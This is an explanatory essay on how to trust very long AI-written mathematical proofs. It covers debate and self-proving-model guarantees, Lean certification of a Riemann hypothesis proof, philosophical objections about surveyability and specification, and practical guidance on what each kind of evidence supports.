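Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do better. Suppose that an argument has n steps and needs all of them, and that Bob and the judge can find out whether a step is right only by examining it. If they examine m steps between them, then for some flawed version of the argument, their chance of accepting it differs from their chance of accepting the sound version by at most m/n. For 100 steps out of 10,000, the difference is at most 1 percentage point, the same as for random reading. Doubly-efficient debate stays within this limit because Bob, a model, examines every step in place of a person.

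The theorem assumes that an error can be found only by reading the step that contains it. Mathematicians can also expose an error without reading the faulty step, by testing a lemma on small cases, noticing that it contradicts a known result, or seeing that the method would also prove something false. The theorem gives no estimate of how often such tests succeed, so it leaves open how well a skilled critic can do in practice.

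Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reached a similar limit by a different method. They object that debate requires two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth, and they show how a judge can use a single untrusted model instead. The judge needs only about 1/ε spot checks if the conclusion would still hold with a fraction ε of the human judgements it relies on being wrong. If it would hold with 1 per cent of them wrong, the judge needs on the order of a hundred checks.

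One suggestion is to make fragile conclusions more reliable through repetition, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. The closest equivalent in mathematics would be to prove every lemma in several different ways, so that no single error could leave the theorem unproved. This would make the whole proof several times longer, and it would help only if the different proofs of a lemma did not share the same mistakes.

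### Experiments with judges

All of these guarantees also assume that the judge gets the last small question right, at least on average. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested how judges behave in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, with five experiments on 507 people and more than 40 experiments on language models.

Debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker models, and its effect on AI judges varied by model. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 per cent before it heard any arguments to 90.4 per cent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although a fall of that size could be due to chance. Both models started with high accuracy, so they had little room to improve.

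These results are hard to apply to long proofs. A judge of a scientific discovery can weigh several pieces of evidence, so one wrong detail need not change the verdict. A relevant test for proofs would hide a single error in at least a hundred pages and give the debaters no hint of where it was.

### Models that answer to a fixed checker

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) replace the human judge with an ordinary program. A "self-proving" model answers a problem and then replies to questions from this program, which accepts or rejects the answer. People write the program by hand and prove in advance that it rarely accepts a wrong answer, whatever the problem and however powerful the model.

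The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is a good example, because a correct answer has a very short proof. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18 and adds the numbers 4 and −5. The program confirms that 18 divides both and that

4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18.

Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the proof can be the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger. The program that checks the proof does not need to know how the model found its answer.

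They describe two ways to train such models. One uses records of exchanges that ended with the program accepting the answer. The other has the model interact with the program and rewards the model each time the program accepts. They note that developers have since widely adopted the second method, under the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards".

The model may fail to prove some of its answers, and training can only make this less common on average. The guarantee on the checking program, however, holds for every question. If the program accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 1 per cent, then two runs with fresh random choices both accept it with probability at most 0.01 per cent. Running a verifier model twice gives no such guarantee, because the second run may repeat the first one's mistake.

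A model that writes Lean proofs is self-proving in this sense, with the Lean kernel as the program. Nobody has written a program with the same guarantee for natural-language proofs. Such a program would have to decide whether an English sentence follows from the ones before it.

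## What grounds there are for believing a proof no one has understood

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann hypothesis a day after Alpöge released his code, when nobody could yet explain the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, who had devised the tests they applied, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Whether anyone should believe a theorem whose proof nobody understands depends on how proofs produce belief, which people were already arguing about in the 1970s.

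### Belief through reading and reuse

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. People read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use the theorem in their own work. Each of these activities can expose an error, for instance when a student gets stuck on a false step or a consequence contradicts a known result. The three were arguing against formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that computer programs do what they should. In their view, such proofs were so long and mechanical that nobody would read them, so people could never come to believe them through this process.

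Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, think that the later success of proof assistants did not refute the 1979 paper. They read it as claiming that readers make mathematics trustworthy, so a proof that nobody can read is not trustworthy even if a machine accepts it. They do not read it as predicting that mechanical checking would fail.

The Riemann proof is a strong counterexample, because mathematicians believed it first and are only now beginning to read it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for Thorne's talk. They did not need to hear his explanation before accepting the theorem.

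Even so, a social process had already tested some of what the proof relied on. Experts had vetted Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and people had used, attacked and repaired Lean's kernel for years. People can scrutinise a short statement and a small program in the way the 1979 paper describes, then use the program to check whether a proof of any length establishes the statement. The paper seems right that trust comes from this kind of scrutiny, but wrong that readers must scrutinise the proof itself.

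Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, mention that one reason for trusting famous long proofs is that somebody would have spotted a major error by now. This reason applies only if people have been checking the proof. If nobody reads a 60,000-page natural-language proof for ten years, it is no more credible than when it was posted.

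### Who checks the definitions, and who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the 1979 authors, renewed the argument in November 2026, after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they object to AI-written proofs on three grounds, which they call specification, regress and utility.

Specification is the work of saying exactly what a theorem is about. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

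V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler took it for granted that the solid had no holes. A picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4, and it took mathematicians another hundred years to find a definition that excludes such cases. A model that writes its own definitions can make similar mistakes, and the kernel won't object.

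This justifies reading a theorem's statement closely, but it is a weak reason to distrust every unread proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean code for the ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026, and found that the statements were about 0.25% the size of the proofs. However, the statements introduced 218 new definitions, and checking those takes a specialist who also reads Lean.

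Such people were missing from a dispute over one of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. Connes conjectured, roughly, that two groups of a certain kind must be the same if they give rise to the same algebra. Within a day, a critic objected that OpenAI's groups were not of that kind. An OpenAI mathematician published a rebuttal, and other people found an apparent mistake in the critique, which itself looked machine-written. The argument was still going on four weeks later, and some participants had decided who was right by asking language models.

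Kallel and El Louadi present the dispute as one a formal check could not settle, but they also report that the Lean statement includes the disputed condition with its standard definition. If so, the kernel has checked that OpenAI's groups satisfy the condition, and the objection fails as long as the checkers are sound. Another condition, property (T), is more open to doubt because the code defines it using a restricted range of spaces. A specialist could say whether the restriction matters. OpenAI's records describe the code as "agent-reviewed".

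DeMillo and Lipton's second objection, regress, is that someone has to check the checker. They list what a reader must trust: the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. They cite a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, who showed that inspecting a program is not enough if the tools that compile it are untrustworthy.

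The list is too long, because a formal proof doesn't require anyone to trust the model's reasoning, and the translation matters only for the statement. The other items are real risks, but running several independent checkers on different machines reduces each of them. DeMillo and Lipton blame shared blind spots for the false proof that got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda in the summer, but de Moura says the two programs had unrelated bugs.

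They also warn that one false result in a shared library could let someone prove anything, leaving large amounts of mathematics on an inconsistent foundation. That is true in principle, but if someone finds a bug in the checker, people can fix it and rerun the checker on every proof it ever accepted. Refereed papers can't be rechecked this way, because the referees may have forgotten the paper, retired or died.

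### Does a proof have to fit in one mind?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different worry in 1979, about the four-colour theorem. A computer had gone through the cases, so "no mathematician has seen a proof", as Tanswell and Berg quote him. Tymoczko held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can grasp and verify it as a whole. He argued that a computer experiment had filled a gap in the reasoning, so people knew the theorem empirically, as they know results in physics, and not by reasoning alone.

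Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that many traditional proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that people did the calculations correctly. The classification of finite simple groups also fails Tymoczko's test, since no one person can survey thousands of pages by many authors. Tanswell and Berg doubt that checking the four-colour cases was beyond human patience, noting that the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels.

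Nobody will survey 17 million lines of Lean, so Tymoczko would presumably say that we know the Riemann hypothesis only empirically. We can accept that, because empirical evidence can be very strong. Relying on Lean means believing that several computers ran several programs correctly, whereas a refereed paper is reliable only if two or three busy people noticed every mistake. The formal proofs of the Kepler conjecture and the classification exposed faults that had survived years of specialist reading. There is no good figure for how often referees miss errors, but a formal check of the right statement looks like much better evidence than refereeing that a theorem is true.

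But mathematicians want more from a proof than reliability. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers picks a number at random and does a calculation that every prime passes. A composite number passes at most a quarter of the time, so it passes ten independent rounds less than once in a million. Passing ten rounds may well be more reliable evidence than a complicated published proof, yet mathematicians don't count it as a proof. Tanswell and Berg discuss a suggestion by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran that a proof must be transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps. With Miller–Rabin, the expert also has to believe that the numbers were chosen at random.

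An expert could in principle be convinced by a Lean proof just from reading it, since every step is in the file, but not in practice if it has millions of lines. The classification of finite simple groups raised a milder form of this problem. Mathematicians who worked on the classification believed that its proof contained many errors but that experts could easily fix them all. Only people who know a proof well can judge whether its errors are fixable, so nobody can judge this for a natural-language proof that no one has read.

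Tanswell and Berg conclude that a proof by a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable models become. They argue that we can't be sure a model has the same concepts as mathematicians, and that checking its proofs is harder than checking a person's. They don't think translating the proof into Lean would provide the missing justification.

Their argument has some force for natural-language proofs, where a model may use a familiar word in a slightly different sense. In a Lean proof, the kernel uses each definition exactly as written, so a misunderstood concept can cause an error only by making the theorem state something other than what was intended. Someone may still want to reserve the phrase "mathematical justification" for arguments that a person has followed, but that is a separate question from whether to believe the theorem.

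### Taking Lean's word for it

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, believes claims that people have verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he does not *know* that OpenAI's October results are true, and won't until he has studied them and convinced himself.

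Friedman's model is Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean can do the sceptic's checking, but Friedman thinks a person gains understanding by playing the sceptic. For example, anyone who tests the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points by trying to picture a third will fail, and will better understand why there isn't one.

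"Authority" covers two situations here. Someone who believes the Lean community's statement is relying on testimony, while someone who downloads the exported Riemann proof and runs a checker on it is relying on an instrument, as an astronomer relies on a telescope. A rival who hopes to find a mistake can do the same. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs are special because anyone can, in principle, check one without trusting anybody. A formal proof keeps more of this independence than a paper that only a dozen specialists can follow.

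Friedman's standard is also very strict. A mathematician who cites the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 100 authors and has read few of them. By his test, most mathematicians know only a small part of the mathematics they use. He is more convincing when he says that a certificate doesn't give him what studying a proof does.

### Using a theorem without understanding it

DeMillo and Lipton's last objection is about utility. They ask what use it is to know that a proof exists if nobody can read it, even when the statement is right and the checker has no bugs. They compare this to knowing the trillionth digit of π.

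In 1976 Gary Miller showed that the primality test needs no random numbers if the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later proved that, on the same assumption, trying every number up to 2(ln *n*)² is enough, where *n* is the number under test and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 100-digit number, that takes at most about 106,000 calculations. Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which is the form Bach's result needs, so a number that passes all the calculations is now certainly prime.

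Other methods could already prove that a number is prime, so the practical gain is small. But the example shows that a programmer can use the theorem without knowing why it holds. Mathematicians have proved many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition from all of them.

A readable proof also gives people a method they can reuse. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements with far more pairs. According to Kallel and El Louadi, five mathematicians posted a short version of the proof the same day and traced its main ideas to earlier work. One of them, Will Sawin, then worked out an explicit constant. Avigad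 and colleagues list this among the AI results that the community has built on.

Following an argument can also show why a result holds and where it stops holding. A well-known proof of Euler's formula removes one face from the solid and stretches the rest out flat. It then takes the flat network apart piece by piece, in steps that don't change V − E + F. A picture frame with one face removed can't be stretched flat, so a careful reader will discover that the theorem needs a condition about holes, even if the author forgot to state it. A certificate for the same theorem guarantees the formula for whatever solids the code defines, but doesn't show which conditions matter.

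### What remains for mathematicians

In *After Math* (2026), written four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one. A logical proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use. For most of history the two came together, because nobody could produce an enormous valid deduction without understanding its main ideas. They conclude that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not a solution.

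This is partly a choice of words. The theorem is proved, and calling it a mere "answer" does not make it less certain. They concede that the opposite failure is at least as serious, and cite Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who complained in 1993 about a theorem of William Thurston's. Thurston had a major insight about three-dimensional spaces, but his proofs were too incomplete for others to rely on, which could make the result a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

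They also deny that mathematics is only problem solving. Mathematicians also develop concepts, find new questions, connect distant subjects and teach. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example from his own work in algebra. His second-best theorem was "shockingly easy to prove" once he had found the right definitions, which was the hard part. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but his definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other people.

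McBurnett quotes a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Terence Tao called for mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion". This includes explaining and refereeing proofs, and finding the right proof of a result to replace its first one.

It is less clear whether people will keep doing this work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports on a proof from OpenAI's October release that introduced no new concepts but revealed hidden connections between old ones. Connecting distant ideas is one of the activities De Toffoli and Duede list. Their argument explains why people would still want understanding if AI could answer every question, but it doesn't show that only people can produce that understanding.

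### How far people have got with the Riemann proof

Within about two weeks of Alpöge's release, mathematicians could explain the end of the argument but not the difficult part before it. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), sets out the overall plan of the argument.

1. Add up the primes and their powers to some point *x*, with suitable weights, and subtract the total one would expect. The difference measures how irregular the primes are.
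2. Show that certain combinations of such differences stay below x^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. This has to hold at every point of a stretch from *Y* to Y^(3/2), and there must be such stretches as far out as one likes.
3. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, this bound would fail somewhere in every stretch far enough out. So there is no such zero.
4. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs, placed symmetrically about the line with real part ½. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

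Steps 3 and 4 use fairly standard methods, and Lean has checked separately that the theorem follows if the bound in step 2 holds. All the difficulty is in step 2, which uses the long chains of theta lifts that Claude suggested and several other advanced theories. The complete Lean proof establishes the bound but doesn't make it easy to see why the bound holds.

Other attempts to explain the proof stop at about the same place. Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a similar bound and works through the simplest case in full, but does not prove the bound. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, posted on 2 December, Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation that needs the values of a weighted sum over certain primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz says in the abstract that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound.

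The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was much easier to understand. This weaker statement is that all the zeros lie at least some fixed distance to the left of the line with real part 1. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, and number theorists had worked through it by 19 October, helped by its partial reliance on techniques that two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered. Alpöge has admitted that he has little mastery of some of the theory in his own proof, so he can't simply explain it to others.

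Models have been very good at shortening the formal proof. Luke Sernau's group at Anthropic used Claude to produce the 76,000-line version, and Rubinstein reports that its five theorems have the same wording as the originals. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. According to Jay, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the short version takes an hour or two on a 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory.

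The short version therefore proves exactly the same theorems, but no kernel checks whether it uses the same argument. The more readable edition has 477,000 lines, including explanations. The kernel doesn't check the explanations either, so readers have to judge whether they describe the code correctly.

Avigad and colleagues give a reason not to expect AI-written code to be very readable. In February 2026 a company called Math, Inc. used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already working to formalise. The team found it easier to discard the company's code and write their own, with plenty of help from AI, than to clean it up.

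No complete short prose version of the Riemann proof exists. Rubinstein's model-assisted guide is the most detailed attempt so far, but it still lacks the part nobody understands. Even a full prose version would need checking, because DeDeo and Duede (2026) argue in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that a formal proof is not enough to justify a particular written one.

### Conditions for publishing AI-written proofs

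In June 2026 an interdisciplinary group of researchers published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, a set of professional guidelines for using AI in the field. Mathematicians discussed it at their international congress in Philadelphia that summer, according to the newsletter Silicon Reckoner. De Toffoli and Duede quote two of the guidelines, to "adhere to principles of open science" and to "affirm the humanity of authorship", and report a widespread view that AI companies have ignored these and many of the others. OpenAI named only itself as the author of its October manuscripts, which Friedman calls highly unusual. Since these are only professional guidelines, a company that ignores them risks little beyond criticism.

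Under a much older rule, the American Mathematical Society accepts "all reasonable contributed paper abstracts" for talks at its meetings, as Steven Weintraub, one of its associate secretaries, wrote in May 2025. The screening mainly removes unintelligible papers and elementary "proofs" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and acceptance does not certify that a result is correct.

DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit an abstract and send someone to defend the definitions and answer questions from the audience. A company that did this would risk its reputation, which they think it avoids by posting hundreds of files online.

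The challenge would test whether anyone at the company understands the proof, and the questions might expose a badly stated theorem. But it would be a poor test of whether the proof is correct, because an audience can't check a long argument during a talk, and a good speaker may make a false proof sound convincing. Alpöge might also struggle with questions about theta lifts even if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct.

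### What a user can do with each kind of evidence

If a mathematician wants to use a theorem from a long AI-written proof in her own work, the evidence for the theorem determines what she can reasonably do.

| Evidence | What she can do with the theorem |
|---|---|
| The model says its proof is correct | Treat the theorem as a conjecture, test it on examples and look for a counterexample |
| A verifier model approves the proof | Treat the theorem as a more promising conjecture, and consider asking an expert to read the proof |
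| Experts have read the whole proof | Cite the theorem, and reuse the methods and lemmas they checked |
| Several checkers accept a formal proof, and experts have vetted the statement | Rely on the theorem exactly as stated, but not on an accompanying paper |

A mathematician who has only a model's assessment that a proof is correct can still publish a result that begins "if this theorem is true", as mathematicians have done with the Riemann hypothesis for over a century. She should keep that condition, and be careful about spending a year on work that would be worthless if the theorem were false.

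Expert reading lets a mathematician use a proof in more ways than a formal check does, but gives her less assurance that the proof is correct. She can adapt the argument to a new problem and ask the readers which steps worried them. For a very long proof, she also needs to know which parts they read. If one expert read chapters 1 to 5 and another read chapters 8 to 12, nobody has vouched for chapters 6 and 7.

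A formal check supports only the exact statement that was checked. Suppose a mathematician wants to apply the theorem to a case just outside its conditions. Someone who understood the proof might see at once that it also works for her case, but the formal check alone gives her no reason to think so. She would have to prove the missing case, perhaps by asking a model for another Lean proof.

If nobody has vetted the formal statement, someone deciding whether to believe the proof has to read the statement herself, along with every definition that doesn't come from an established library. For the Connes counterexample, that means reading 223 lines with 22 new definitions. Unless she knows both operator algebras and Lean, she should wait for someone who knows both to check them.
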